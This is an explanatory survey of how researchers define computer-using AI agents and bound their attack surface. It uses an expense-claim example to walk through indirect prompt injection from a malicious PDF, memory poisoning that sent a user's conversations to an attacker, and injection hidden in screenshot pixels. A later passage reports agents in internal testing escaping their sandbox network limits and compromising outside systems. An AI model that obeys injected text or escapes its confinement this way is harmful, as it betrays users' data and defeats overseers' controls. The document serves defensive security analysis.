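# Defining a computer-using agent for safety analysis: components, permissions and interfaces that bound its attack surface

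## What a computer-using agent does and what an attack surface is

A computer-using agent is an AI system that operates a computer for a person. It reads the screen, clicks, types, runs commands and calls other programs until the task is finished or somebody stops it. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves the person to act on it, the agent acts directly, using any files, apps and accounts it can reach through the computer.

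Several companies sell such agents to the public. Friedman (2026), in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*, announced on 19 November that Google's Gemini app for the Mac can now handle repetitive tasks by navigating apps and websites. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes three plugins for the ChatGPT desktop app: Computer works in desktop apps, Browser works in a browser built into the ChatGPT app, and Chrome works in the user's regular browser, including sites where the user is already signed in. Anthropic offers computer use in beta inside Claude Cowork, a part of its desktop app. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the Claude model first tries a connector (a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack), then a browser, and operates the screen only when neither will do. A computer-using agent may therefore do much of a task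 without clicking anything.

A computer-using agent product consists of a language model, the software around it, the tools that software can call and the accounts it is signed in to. Researchers differ on which of these parts they count as "the agent", so anyone listing the ways an attacker could harm the product must first decide which parts to include.

### One turn of the loop

All of these products work in a cycle. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, a Microsoft study, divide it into five steps:

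1. The agent captures a screenshot, or the structured data behind a web page.
2. It combines this observation with the user's instructions, its memory and the history of the task so far.
3. The model reasons about what to do next.
4. The model issues an action, such as a click or some text to type, and a separate piece of software executes it.
5. The agent observes the result, and the cycle starts again.

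*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same thing as a policy, a rule for choosing actions: π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t, the agent picks an action aₜ given its internal state hₜ, its latest observation oₜ, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. The user supplies g and perhaps some of c. Much of oₜ comes from whoever wrote the page or document on the screen, and because the agent updates hₜ at each step, something it read at step 3 can still affect what it does at step 30.

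The fourth step hides the most important division in the system, which is between the model that requests actions and the application that carries them out. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, explains that Claude does not connect directly to the computing environment. The developer's application receives Claude's requests, translates them into actions, captures the results and sends them back. When the model "clicks", it produces a short structured message with the name of a tool and a pair of pixel coordinates, and nothing happens on the screen until another program turns that message into a mouse event. According to OpenAI's guide, a request can arrive marked "completed" before the application has carried it out, because the label means only that the model has finished writing the request.

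The agent runtime is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it observations, carries out its chosen actions and stores its state. Developers also call it a harness or an orchestrator. Without a runtime, a model can only describe what it would do. Some safety measures also depend on the runtime. In Google's system for developers, a response can carry a label marking an action as requiring confirmation. The developer's application must then ask the user before going ahead, and the label has no effect if the developer leaves out that step.

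An agent can also take several actions between looks at the screen, so "one look, one click" is a simplification. Anthropic's model can return a batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, which the runtime performs in order, stopping at the first failure. Because a batch can complete a multistep operation within one turn, Anthropic tells developers who want a human to approve consequential actions to check before each action. OpenAI goes further and recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate the interface by writing short programs, where a single call can contain loops and conditions.

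### An expense claim

Suppose a person asks an agent on a personal laptop to collect this month's receipts from email, open the PDF attachments, fill in an employer's web expense form and save a copy to disk. Google's *The new era of browsing* reports that testers have already used auto browse, Chrome's agent feature, to file expense reports. Auto browse can also fill in a form with information from a PDF and, if the user allows it, sign in to sites with Google's password manager.

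| Step | What the agent reads | What it changes | Whose authority it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the receipts | Inbox, senders' names, message text | Messages become "read" | The user's email account |
| Open the attachments | Text and images in the PDFs | New files in the downloads folder | The user's account on the laptop |
| Fill in the form | The expense site's pages, labels and error messages | Form fields, then a submitted claim | The user's account at the employer |
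| Save a copy | Folder names, the save window | A new file on disk | The user's account on the laptop |

The user wrote only one sentence of this input. Anyone who knows the email address can add to the first two rows by sending a message with a PDF attached. Screenshots also include whatever else is open, so the agent takes in things nobody meant to give it. Anthropic advises users to close sensitive files and apps first. Unless the model runs on the laptop, the screenshots also go to the company that provides the model.

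The last column depends on the setup. ChatGPT's built-in browser keeps its own browser state, and OpenAI directs users to the Chrome extension when a task needs their existing cookies and signed-in sessions. Cowork's browser is also separate from the user's own, although Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* says users can import cookies to stay signed in. In the expense example, the agent works in the user's regular browser, so it can reach the mailbox and expense site that the task requires, but also the bank, the online shop and any other site where the user is still signed in.

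### Five terms from security

A **trust boundary** is a line in a system where data or control passes between parties trusted to different degrees. A stranger's PDF crosses one when its text enters the model's input.

A **permission** is a right to do a particular kind of thing, granted by an operating system, an app or a website. On a Mac, for example, OpenAI's *Computer Use* asks users to grant the company's coding agent, Codex, the Screen Recording permission so that it can see an app and the Accessibility permission so that it can click and type. Permissions are usually much broader than individual actions. The right to click covers both the button that files a taxi receipt and the button that deletes the mailbox.

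**Ambient authority** is permission that a program holds because of the account or session it runs in, without naming or requesting it for each action. The expense site accepts the claim because the browser is signed in, and it cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. OpenAI warns users that sites may treat the agent's approved clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account.

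A **confused deputy** is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it on their behalf.

**Indirect prompt injection** occurs when an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page or file, as if its user had given them. Anthropic states that Claude sometimes follows commands found in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Anthropic has trained the model to resist these commands and runs classifiers (small detection models) on the screenshots, but it still tells developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data and actions.

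In the expense claim example, one of the "receipts" might come from an attacker and contain text asking the agent to include another private document with the claim. The attacker cannot open the user's files, so the attack relies on the agent's access to them. If the agent complies, an indirect prompt injection has crossed the trust boundary at the PDF and made the agent a confused deputy that misuses its ambient authority. No permission check fails, because the agent was allowed to read the file and submit the form.

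### Measuring an attack surface

An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put data into a system, get data out of it or invoke its functions. Michael Howard introduced the idea informally for the Windows operating system. *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) then defined it formally and provided a way to measure it. That report superseded the earlier *An Attack Surface Metric*.

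They start with a system s and its environment, which contains a user U (who plays the attacker), a shared store of data D and all the other systems T. The attack surface of s is a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩:

- M is the set of entry points and exit points. These are the system's methods, meaning functions in its code, that receive data from the environment or send data out to it.
- C is the set of channels, such as network connections, through which the user or another system communicates with s.
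- I is the set of untrusted data items. These are files, cookies, database records and other lasting data that s reads or writes directly and that the attacker can get at too.

Counting these would be misleading, since a function that runs with an administrator's rights is worth more to an attacker than one that does not. Manadhata and colleagues therefore give each item a ratio, which can be written der for short:

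der = damage potential ÷ attacker effort

Damage potential depends on a method's privilege, a channel's protocol or a data item's type. Effort depends on the access rights that the attacker has to acquire before using the item. The measure of the whole attack surface is then three sums:

⟨ Σ der(m) for all m in M, Σ der(c) for all c in C, Σ der(d) for all d in I ⟩

The calculation below covers a small part of the expense claim, where s is the model and its runtime together. All the numbers are invented, on a scale from 1 to 5.

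| Item | Kind | Damage potential | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function that reads email | Entry point | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Function that reads the expense page | Entry point | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Function that submits the form | Exit point | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Connection to the mail service | Channel | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Connection to the expense site | Channel | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Downloaded PDF | Untrusted data item | 3 | 1 | 3 |
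| Saved copy of the claim | Untrusted data item | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

The three functions have the same damage potential because they all run with the user's privileges. Effort is 1 where an attacker only needs to send an email, and 4 where they would first need an account with the employer or on the laptop. The result is ⟨6, 2.5, 3.75⟩.

These figures mean nothing alone, as the method is for comparing similar systems or versions of one system. So suppose that the runtime opens only messages from the employer's own travel-booking system, and that the restriction holds. Effort rises from 1 to 4 for the email function, the mail connection and the PDF, and the result falls to ⟨3, 1, 1.5⟩. The model is the same as before. (The agent has also become less useful, since plenty of receipts come from hotels and taxi firms.)

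Manadhata and colleagues tried their method on mail and file-transfer servers, and it fits an agent less well in two respects. First, it measures an attacker's effort only by the access rights needed. It leaves out the work of writing a message that the model will obey, so a model that resists nearly every injection gets the same score as one that follows them all. Getting a message into an inbox takes almost no effort, so the metric doesn't capture much of the real difference between two agents.

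The second is indirect entry points, their term for methods that receive outside data through another part of the same system. They had no tool that could find these automatically, so they describe their own measurements as underestimates. The gap may be tolerable on a mail server. In an agent, however, the text of an email enters the model's context and can influence every later click, form entry and saved file, so nearly every action the runtime can perform is an indirect entry point for the sender. The metric also leaves out side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns something from a system without exchanging data with it in the ordinary way, for instance by observing its timing.

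### What a definition fixes

The method begins with "given a system, s". It is easy to say what s is for a mail server, but for an agent someone has to decide what s includes. If s were the model alone, the table above would list one way in (whatever the runtime sends the model), one way out (whatever the model returns), and no files or web forms.

A definition fixes what is inside the system, who is trusted, what is protected and what is assumed. Jones and colleagues are unusually explicit about these. Their attacker is remote and can control web content, linked files, the layout of an interface and the output of external tools, but cannot compromise the agent platform or the model's weights. They trust the user's session. Their list of attacker goals shows what they want to protect, including signed-in accounts, the agent's memory, secret tokens and the step where a human confirms an action.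 They assume that the agent has stored cookies and persistent memory, that the user does not have to sign in again between tasks, and that existing filters are fallible.

Each choice excludes some threats from the analysis. Jones and colleagues assume that no attacker tampers with the runtime's own code, so their analysis does not cover that threat. In the expense claim, an analyst who trusts the employer's site will not consider that someone might plant instructions in the form's help text. An analyst who trusts the user will overlook threats to the employer, which might well want protection from a user who tells the agent to pad the claim.

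An assumption that is true of one product can also be false of a closely related one. Anthropic tells developers that computer use requires a sandbox, which is an enforced limit on the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. But it tells people who turn on computer use in Cowork that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". An analysis that assumes a sandbox could therefore be badly wrong about Cowork, even if both products use the same model.

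## Four ways researchers draw the boundary

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 each define what belongs to the agent, and together they draw the boundary in four places: around the agent's abilities to see, think and act; around the signed-in session it works in; around a product's whole life, from training to updates; or between the model and everything else. The papers discuss many of the same attacks but differ on which part of the system an attack belongs to, who could have stopped it and whether it counts as a security failure.

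### Perception, brain and action

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the literature in *JARVIS or Ultron?* and split the agent into components. They define a computer-using agent as a system that is built on a large language model and works with graphical interfaces and other programs roughly as a person does.

Their definition covers four types of agent:

- Operating-system agents work on desktops and laptops through the system's own interfaces.
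- Graphical-interface agents operate the visible controls of applications.
- Web agents browse sites, retrieve data and submit forms.
- Device-control agents manage hardware across different platforms.

The types overlap. The agent handling the expense claim acts as a web agent when it fills in the form and as an operating-system agent when it saves a copy to disk.

Every type has the same three components. Perception gathers information from the screen, system logs and the user. The brain interprets that information and decides what to do, using memory and planning. Action carries out the decision on the operating system, an application or a website. The agent runtime isn't a separate component in this scheme, so its jobs are divided among the three. Capturing the screen is part of perception, delivering a click is part of action, and keeping notes between tasks is part of the brain, even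 if the notes are stored in an ordinary file.

Ada Chen and colleagues built their list of threats by searching academic databases and preprint servers for work from 2022 onward. Their keyword search found more than 700 candidates, and 124 remained after they removed duplicates and papers that did not deal directly with threats or defenses. The list therefore reflects what researchers have written about, which may differ from what attackers prioritize. It also draws mainly on public, English-language work, and Chen and colleagues did not test how the threats compare in severity.

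Eight of the threats are intrinsic, which means they come from the agent's own training, configuration or limits. The other eight are extrinsic, which means an attacker or a malicious user triggers them. Each threat has a source (environment, prompt, model or user) and affects one or more components. The table below lists only the main sources.

| Threat | Kind | Main source | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
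| Misreading buttons, forms and icons | Intrinsic | Model | Perception |
| Scheduling errors, such as steps in the wrong order | Intrinsic | Model | Brain |
| Misalignment with the user's intent or the situation | Intrinsic | Model | Brain |
| Hallucination | Intrinsic | Model | Brain |
| Too much text for the model's input | Intrinsic | Model | Brain |
| Insensitivity to social and cultural norms | Intrinsic | Model | Brain |
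| Slow responses | Intrinsic | Model | Brain, action |
| Errors in calls to other programs | Intrinsic | Model | Action |
| Adversarial attack, such as a subtly altered image | Extrinsic | Environment | Perception |
| Prompt injection | Extrinsic | Environment, prompt | Perception, brain |
| Jailbreak, which gets around the model's safety rules | Extrinsic | Prompt | Perception, brain |
| Memory attack | Extrinsic | Model | Brain, action |
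| Backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in training | Extrinsic | Model | Brain, action |
| Reasoning gap attack, which uses conflicting signals | Extrinsic | Model | Brain |
| System sabotage | Extrinsic | User | Action |
| Web hacking with the agent as the tool | Extrinsic | User | Action |

Permissions do not appear in any column of the table, whether as a source, a component or a threat. Sandboxing appears among the defenses, but permissions come up only in passing, for instance when the survey mentions that a scheduling error can cause problems with privileges. So if two agents run the same model and only one can open the user's mailbox, the table describes both the same way.

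The "source" column also mixes the place where an attack enters with the weakness it exploits. A reasoning gap attack feeds the agent conflicting images and text, so it enters through the screen, yet the survey lists the model as its main source and the environment as a minor one. For prompt injection, it lists the environment and the prompt, where the attack enters, as the main sources. Someone using the column to decide where to put a defense would find the entry point in some rows and the weakness in others.

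### The signed-in session

Jones and colleagues begin with the five-step loop and add the user's signed-in session, the agent's memory and the authority the user has delegated. Their attacker is remote and can only supply content. They assume that no fine-grained limits apply to the delegated authority while the agent runs, so an agent permitted to use an account can do whatever that account allows. They also assume a sandboxed browser or file system, but they expect requests for human review to be as fallible as the filters.

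From this starting point they derive seven risks:

1. Deceptive interfaces. The agent plans from a still image, and the screen may mislead it or change before it acts.
2. Remote code execution. A chain of harmless-looking steps ends with the attacker's code running on the machine.
3. Exposed reasoning. The model's written working leaks, along with its plans and its judgments about what to trust.
4. Bypassed human review. The agent takes a risky action for a safe one and never asks for confirmation.
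5. Indirect prompt injection.
6. Identity ambiguity and over-delegation. Other services cannot distinguish the agent from the user, and the agent goes beyond what the user meant to hand over.
7. Content harms. The agent spreads false information or pieces together private facts about somebody.

The sixth risk would be hard to express in terms of perception, brain and action, because it concerns the relationship between the agent and an account. Jones and colleagues divide it into three failures. First, the agent acts with the user's credentials, and nothing limits them to the task. Second, memory and the way a task is framed can lead the agent to treat permission given on one occasion as valid on the next. Third, the logs do not show who did what. In the expense example, a user who lets the agent submit October's claim without review might find that it submits November's in the same way,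 and the employer's records would show two ordinary claims from the user.

"Trusting the session" here means only that no attacker has stolen the cookies or signed in as the user. Things the user did not want can still happen in a trusted session, and most of the seven risks concern them.

The list is looser than the threat model behind it. Content harms need no attacker, since an agent can repeat a false claim because it judges sources badly. The seven risks also overlap, because some describe how an attack enters (prompt injection) and others describe an outcome (code execution). A single case study of a deceptive button falls under four of them. The list is a reasonable checklist, but an analyst would learn little from counting the risks.

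Most of the published evidence concerns Operator, an early computer-using agent from OpenAI. Jones and colleagues report finding the same kinds of weakness in several other agents with different tools and models, and they attribute them to a shared design. They keep the details of those systems confidential, so outsiders can check the claim only by testing their own agents.

### From training to maintenance

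Zejian Chen and colleagues treat computer use as a control problem. The terms of their formula, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c), apply to the expense claim as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the expense claim |
|---|---|---|
| π | The policy, a rule for choosing actions | The model, plus whatever the runtime adds to its choices |
| aₜ | The action at step t, from the set 𝒜 that the available controls allow | A click on "Submit" |
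| hₜ | The agent's internal state | The receipts it has found so far |
| oₜ | The observation at step t | A screenshot of the form |
| g | The user's goal | File this month's claim |
| c | The constraints | Ask before submitting |

The observation oₜ is always partial. A window can change after the screenshot is taken, a permission request can appear partway through a plan, and the agent can see some facts about a tool only after calling it.

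The notation has no symbol for permission. Zejian Chen and colleagues instead distinguish in words between the action the model selects and the permission the system then exercises. A click on "Approve" is the same action aₜ in a junior employee's account and in the finance director's, but the consequences are quite different.

They divide the agent into perception, decision and execution, nearly the same trio as in *JARVIS or Ultron?*. The difference is in execution, which also covers how much authority an action carries and how easily someone could inspect or reverse it. They then add four stages in the life of the product:

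- In creation, training data, rewards and the choice of possible actions form the model's habits.
- In deployment, somebody connects the model to real tools, sessions and permissions.
- In operation, the agent works on live tasks and reads material from sources that deserve different degrees of trust.
- In maintenance, the model, the websites and the extensions change, and earlier safety checks may stop being valid.

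The stages matter because a failure can appear in one and originate in another. Suppose the user says "ask me before submitting" and the agent submits the claim anyway. The failure appears in operation, but it may have originated in creation, if training rewarded the model for finishing quickly, or in deployment, if the company never connected an approval step. It may also have originated in operation, if the agent lost the instruction after dozens of screens, or in maintenance, if the employer redesigned its website and a check no longer recognized the "Submit" button. Different people would have to fix each of these problems, and a log of the final click might look the same in all four cases.

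Zejian Chen and colleagues assign each problem to the earliest stage at which it materially entered or at which someone could still have constrained it. For example, giving an agent persistent memory is a deployment choice, misuse of that memory during a task belongs to operation, and a memory fault that follows an update belongs to maintenance.

Read literally, "earliest" would assign almost every failure to creation, since better training could in principle have prevented nearly any of them. They avoid this by asking which stage was the main source of the problem, but that is a judgment on which careful analysts could disagree. They present the framework as an aid to diagnosis and say that real incidents will not always fit one class.

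Their attacker is more powerful than Microsoft's. As well as screen content, retrieved documents and tool outputs, this attacker may influence the training data or the reward signals. Where an agent is open to messages or shared tools, the attacker can use those too. The framework doesn't assume that any software stands between the model's decision and its execution, because some products have such a layer and others don't. It identifies three trust boundaries:

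- between what the user wrote and what the agent reads while working;
- between trusted ways of carrying out actions and external tools or services;
- between memory for one task and memory that lasts across sessions.

In one of the paper's examples, a person asks an agent to download one invoice from a customer portal. A malicious banner instructs the agent to export the whole session history. The agent has a broader upload permission than it needs, and uploads don't require approval. Zejian Chen and colleagues distinguish three possible explanations for the resulting failure. They call it objective corruption if the agent adopted the banner's instruction as its plan. They call it environmental misbinding if the agent was still trying to get only the invoice, but the broad permission and missing approval step allowed an unsafe export. They call it scope overreach if the agent interpreted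 its task too broadly and took extra files, with no clear steering from an attacker.

Each of the three explanations calls for a different remedy: separating trusted from untrusted text for the corrupted objective, tighter permissions for the misbinding, and clearer limits on the task for the overreach. But choosing a remedy requires knowing what the agent was trying to do. According to the paper, unwanted helpfulness, gradual drift and an attacker's theft of data can look alike from outside, and telling them apart would require better records of where each instruction came from. The paper offers no formal causal model, safety proof or new benchmark.

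### The action boundary

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, treats the model as untrusted. This means the analyst makes no assumption about how the model will behave, so the security argument should still hold if someone has manipulated the model, planted a backdoor in it or replaced it. Operating systems already treat ordinary programs this way. The kernel, the core of the system, has to respond safely to any request from any program, including a malicious one.

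The important line is then the **action boundary**, the set of interfaces through which the agent reads or changes protected resources such as files, commands, networks and stored state. The **trusted computing base** is on the other side of this boundary and consists of the components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. For an agent, these include the operating system, the sandbox, the security policy and a **reference monitor**. The reference monitor checks every request against the policy, and the program it checks cannot bypass or alter it. Tools and their outputs are normally outside the trusted computing base, unless enforcement depends on them.

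A request crosses the boundary in stages:

1. The model asks for an action, such as opening a file.
2. The reference monitor intercepts the request before anything happens.
3. It compares the request with the policy, which the user, an administrator or the developer has set. Nothing the agent reads can widen that policy.
4. It allows the action or rejects it.
5. If the action goes ahead, the trusted side also checks that the response contains nothing the model's side may not see.

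Suppose the policy for the expense claim lets the agent open files only in the downloads folder and send data only to the employer's site. Hidden text in the attacker's PDF causes the model to try to attach the user's tax return, but the monitor blocks it from opening the file. By this paper's definition, no security violation has occurred, because the prohibited action never ran. Ada Chen and colleagues would still see a prompt injection that reached perception and the brain. Both descriptions are accurate, but they call for different tests. The first would count how often the file leaves the laptop, and the second how often the model obeys hidden text.

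A monitor that only says yes or no to each request can still miss a leak. The agent has good reason to read a private email and good reason to submit a form, and the harm comes from carrying text from one to the other. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes eleven real attacks on agents, and its summary links all eleven to failures in controlling the flow of information. The traditional remedy is to label each piece of data and track the labels through the program. With a language model this becomes difficult, because the model processes all its input together. If inputs x₁ to xₙ have the sets of labels L(x₁) to L(xₙ), the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries every label:

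L(output) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ)

After a few steps of the expense claim, everything the model writes would carry the labels "private email", "unknown PDF" and "expense site". A rule against sending private email to websites would then block the claim. The paper lists this as an open problem. Exceptions can help, but somebody has to authorize them safely.

Clicks are also harder for a reference monitor to interpret than requests to open a particular file. A request to click at a pair of coordinates contains much less information, so the monitor would need the current contents of the screen to determine whether the click opens a receipt or makes a payment. The paper calls the general problem a semantic gap. People express policies in terms such as "do not share sensitive data", but the monitor receives low-level commands. The policy can also fail to capture what the user meant, and even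 a perfect monitor would then enforce the wrong rule.

One objection to this approach is that models may become robust enough to protect themselves without system-level controls, which add overhead and make agents less useful. The paper acknowledges that model-level defenses block many attacks, but argues that they are not enough because natural-language instructions are ambiguous, a model can behave differently from one run to the next, and attackers have repeatedly got past learned defenses. It therefore recommends both kinds of protection, with the final permission decided outside the model.

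The other objection is that a capable enough model will break out of whatever encloses it. The paper discusses a recent case in which OpenAI was training and testing agents internally, with some of the model's safeguards switched off. The agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a service that supplied software packages. Without direction from any outside attacker, they used this service to communicate with one another and get around the limits on network access, then compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

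The paper responds that the boundary had gaps. All the agents could write to the package service, and it could make internet requests for them, so it should have been subject to the same checks as any other route out. That diagnosis seems right, but it would fit any escape after the event, and it gives only limited help to an engineer who must decide beforehand which shared services could let agents out.

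The paper's case studies focus on external attackers, but its requirements apply to any prohibited action, whether caused by manipulation, a mistake or the model's own goals. It does not address how to remove hallucination, flattery or deception from models, or wider questions about existential risk.

### The agent as an operating system

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, also look outside the model, but they ask whether the runtime deserves the trust people place in it. Their title refers to a processor's privilege levels. An operating system's kernel runs in ring 0, where it can do anything, and ordinary applications run in ring 3. The comparison is loose, since an agent is an ordinary application with the user's rights. Li and colleagues mean that the agent has no lower privilege level inside it, so by default an action prompted by a stranger's web page runs with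 the same authority as one prompted by the user.

They count an agent as an operating system if it meets three criteria:

1. It shares the computer's resources, such as processes, files and network connections, among several activities.
2. The programs it runs, including helper agents and extensions, reach those resources only through a fixed interface that it controls, the tool call.
3. It keeps state that outlasts a session and shapes later ones.

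A chatbot meets none of these, and a simple agent that calls tools but has no memory meets only the second. Li and colleagues find that five widely used systems meet all three: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT.

They then took a list of 116 mechanisms, in 19 groups, from standard operating systems textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each one in agents. Starting from textbooks rather than known attacks can reveal protections that nobody had noticed were missing, such as a trustworthy clock. An agent learns the date from text, so a rule such as "do not deploy before Monday" may depend on whoever supplied that text.

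| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | 11 | It works essentially as in an operating system | Reading files |
| Degraded | 26 | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that covers only some routes | A limit on folders that applies to one tool but not another |
| Missing | 65 | The researchers found no counterpart | A memory limit for each task |
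| Mutated | 14 | It exists but behaves differently | Resuming a session restores its text, not the state of the running program |

Nine mechanisms are also marked "novel" because they raise a problem that operating systems never had. Tokens, the units of text a model processes, are one example because they are a computing resource that also costs money. Only four of the 11 matching mechanisms are protections, and all four are at the boundary between the agent and the computer. Nearly all the protections inside the agent are missing or weak.

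Li and colleagues distinguish a matching mechanism from a degraded one using three tests that James Anderson set out for reference monitors in 1972. A program must not be able to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and the monitor must be simple enough for people to verify. A rule in the model's instructions fails all three tests because the model may not follow it, hostile text can override it, and nobody can prove what effect it will have.

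The count of 65 missing mechanisms may be too high. "Missing" means the researchers found no counterpart, and 84 of the 116 verdicts are based on their own analysis of documents and design. When they tested 25 mechanisms in experiments, two moved from missing to degraded. If the 84 changed at the same rate, about seven more would move (84 × 2 ÷ 25 ≈ 6.7), leaving 58 missing, or half the list. The broad finding would still hold with a fair number of errors.

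The comparison may not be fair, because agents run on top of a real operating system that already isolates memory and enforces file permissions, and they may not need to do the same themselves. Li and colleagues answer that the host's protections apply to the agent as a whole. Those protections cannot separate the user's request from a downloaded extension, or one helper agent from another, because all of these act as the same user. This answer is persuasive for privilege separation and tamper-proof logs, but weaker for some other items. The total also gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing audit trail.

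Two exclusions limit how well the map covers computer-using agents. Li and colleagues leave out the model and its context (the text it is currently working with), which they treat as the processor of their operating system. They also exclude browser and computer-use agents, because products change quickly and OpenAI discontinued Operator, the best-known example, in 2025. The counts therefore describe agents for software developers and don't measure agents that work through the screen. The two kinds of agent are becoming more similar, though. OpenAI's Codex, for instance, can now click and type in Mac apps, and Li and colleagues expect control of a graphical desktop to add mechanisms to the list.

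### The definitions compared

| Paper | What belongs to the system | What the analysis trusts | Where harm can start | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Chen and colleagues | Perception, brain and action | No fixed set of components | Attackers, malicious users and the agent's own errors | Permissions as a category; tests of severity |
| Jones and colleagues | The loop, the signed-in session, memory and delegated authority | The session, the agent platform and the model's weights | Content from a remote attacker | Attacks on the platform or the weights |
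| Zejian Chen and colleagues | Three layers over four stages of the product's life | Some channels for carrying out actions; no assumption of strong enforcement | Content, tools, memory and training data | Formal causal models and safety proofs |
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | The model, the action boundary and the trusted computing base | The trusted computing base, including the policy | Outside content or the model itself | Fixing the model's own flaws; proof that the policy matches the user's intent |
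| Li and colleagues | The runtime and the computer resources it manages | Only mechanisms that pass Anderson's tests | Untrusted text, extensions and files that the agent can alter | The model and its context; browser and computer-use agents |

These definitions treat the same saved note differently. Suppose the expense agent reads on a web page that "claims under $50 need no receipt" and saves this in its memory file. For Ada Chen and colleagues, the note is part of the brain, and the main source of a memory attack is the model. For Jones and colleagues, the attacker has achieved one of the goals they list, a poisoned memory, without touching the agent platform. Zejian Chen and colleagues would ask who decided at deployment that the agent should have a lasting memory, and then how the page's text got into it. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, saving the note is an action that crosses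 the boundary, so the reference monitor could have blocked it. Li and colleagues include the file in their map as stored state that nobody checks, but they leave out the same sentence once it is in the model's context.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar attack that actually occurred. An untrusted document or website planted instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, which then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. The instructions came from the environment, which *JARVIS or Ultron?* does not list as even a minor source of memory attacks.

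## What the agent reads from the screen

Most of the attacks described so far begin with something the agent reads. A computer-using agent can read a screen through four channels: a screenshot, text recognized in an image, the structure behind a web page, and the accessibility tree. The channels differ in who can write to them and what the agent can check through them.

A **screenshot** is a grid of pixels that shows the display at one moment. Anyone or anything that can put content on the screen can affect what the agent reads, including a web page's author, an advertiser, the sender of an email, and any program that opens a window or a notification. The agent can check a button's appearance and position, but not what the button does, which program drew it, or whether it will still be there in a few seconds. A person watching the screen sees the same pixels but may overlook small or faint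 text, and can't tell whether the runtime alters the copy it sends to the model.

**Text recognized in an image.** Optical character recognition (OCR) turns letters in an image into ordinary text. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to help models aim their clicks. The system adds a list of all the text and controls it detects to the model's prompt, with a label, position and type for each. The type distinguishes text from controls, but the list doesn't record who wrote the text, so a label on the employer's form and a line from a stranger's PDF would arrive in the same format. The agent can check that certain words appear in a certain place, as long as the software has read them correctly. A person watching can't spot a misreading because they don't see the list.

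An agent can read a page's document object model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of elements such as headings, links and form fields. The site's developer writes most of the DOM, but advertisements, browser extensions and commenters can add to it. The agent can use it to check things that a picture doesn't show, such as where a link leads or whether a button is disabled, but can't confirm from the DOM that a label is truthful. The DOM also contains hidden elements and many descriptive labels that the browser doesn't draw, so a person watching the screen doesn't see them.

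The **accessibility tree** is a structured description of on-screen elements that an operating system or browser provides to assistive software such as screen readers. It can cover desktop apps, which have no DOM. App developers and website authors supply the elements' names and roles, so the agent can look for a button named "Submit" without working out its position from pixels. The tree is only as accurate as these labels, and people who don't use a screen reader don't see it.

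### When the channels disagree

The structure and the image can differ even without an attack. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of Android screens in which 10.6% of the structure's entries had no valid counterpart in the image, and 37.4% of the screens had at least one such entry.

Zhang and colleagues tested which channel a model follows when two of them conflict. They took real web pages, changed one piece of text in the structure, left the screenshot alone, and asked the model what the screen showed. Their main measure counts only the cases in which the model had answered correctly from the screenshot alone:

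Perception-Fusion Gap = cases where the model then followed the altered structure ÷ cases it had read correctly from the screenshot

The seven models read 85% to 93% of the screenshots correctly, but their gaps ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a gap of 0.51, so in about half of the cases where it could read the screen, it still gave the wrong answer from the structure. For icons and control types, the more capable models mostly relied on the screenshot.

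The same thing happened on pages that nobody had edited. The researchers found 225 mismatches on 38 live websites, including tickers and counters whose captured values went out of date within seconds. Models followed the outdated structure in up to 88% of the stale cases.

Trusting the structure is often reasonable, since it gives exact text where a screenshot may be blurry, and the experiment treats the screenshot as correct by definition. But a person supervising the agent also relies on what the screen shows, so someone who controls only the labels could mislead the agent while the screen looks normal. Zhang and colleagues compared four remedies, and only a check that makes the agent look again when the channels conflict reduced both misdirected actions and task errors.

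### Text that filters never receive

An agent that reads only pixels can't be misled by labels that never appear on the screen, but it reads everything that anyone draws there, including content that many security filters can't read.

A text filter inspects strings, such as the HTML of a page or the body of an email. If an attacker puts the words in an image, the filter receives only a reference to an image file. The words are first read when the model processes the screenshot, and by then they are already in its context. Jones and colleagues describe this as an injection that works "through the pixels". In the expense claim, the attacker's receipt could be a scanned page, from which ordinary text extraction would return nothing.

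*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) has 306 tests that put malicious content in the rendered page, because earlier research had concentrated on text in the HTML. Agents were more likely to act on an injected instruction when it resembled the user's task, and a warning in the system prompt made no significant difference.

A defender can extract the text from a screenshot with OCR and filter it, or use a classifier that examines the image itself, as Anthropic does. Both methods can miss an attack, and neither establishes who wrote the text. A filter also has to cover every channel the agent uses, because one that examines only screenshots would miss an instruction in a hidden label.

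### The gap between looking and clicking

The screen can change while the model is deciding what to do. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, in which a program checks something and then acts on the result after it has stopped being true.

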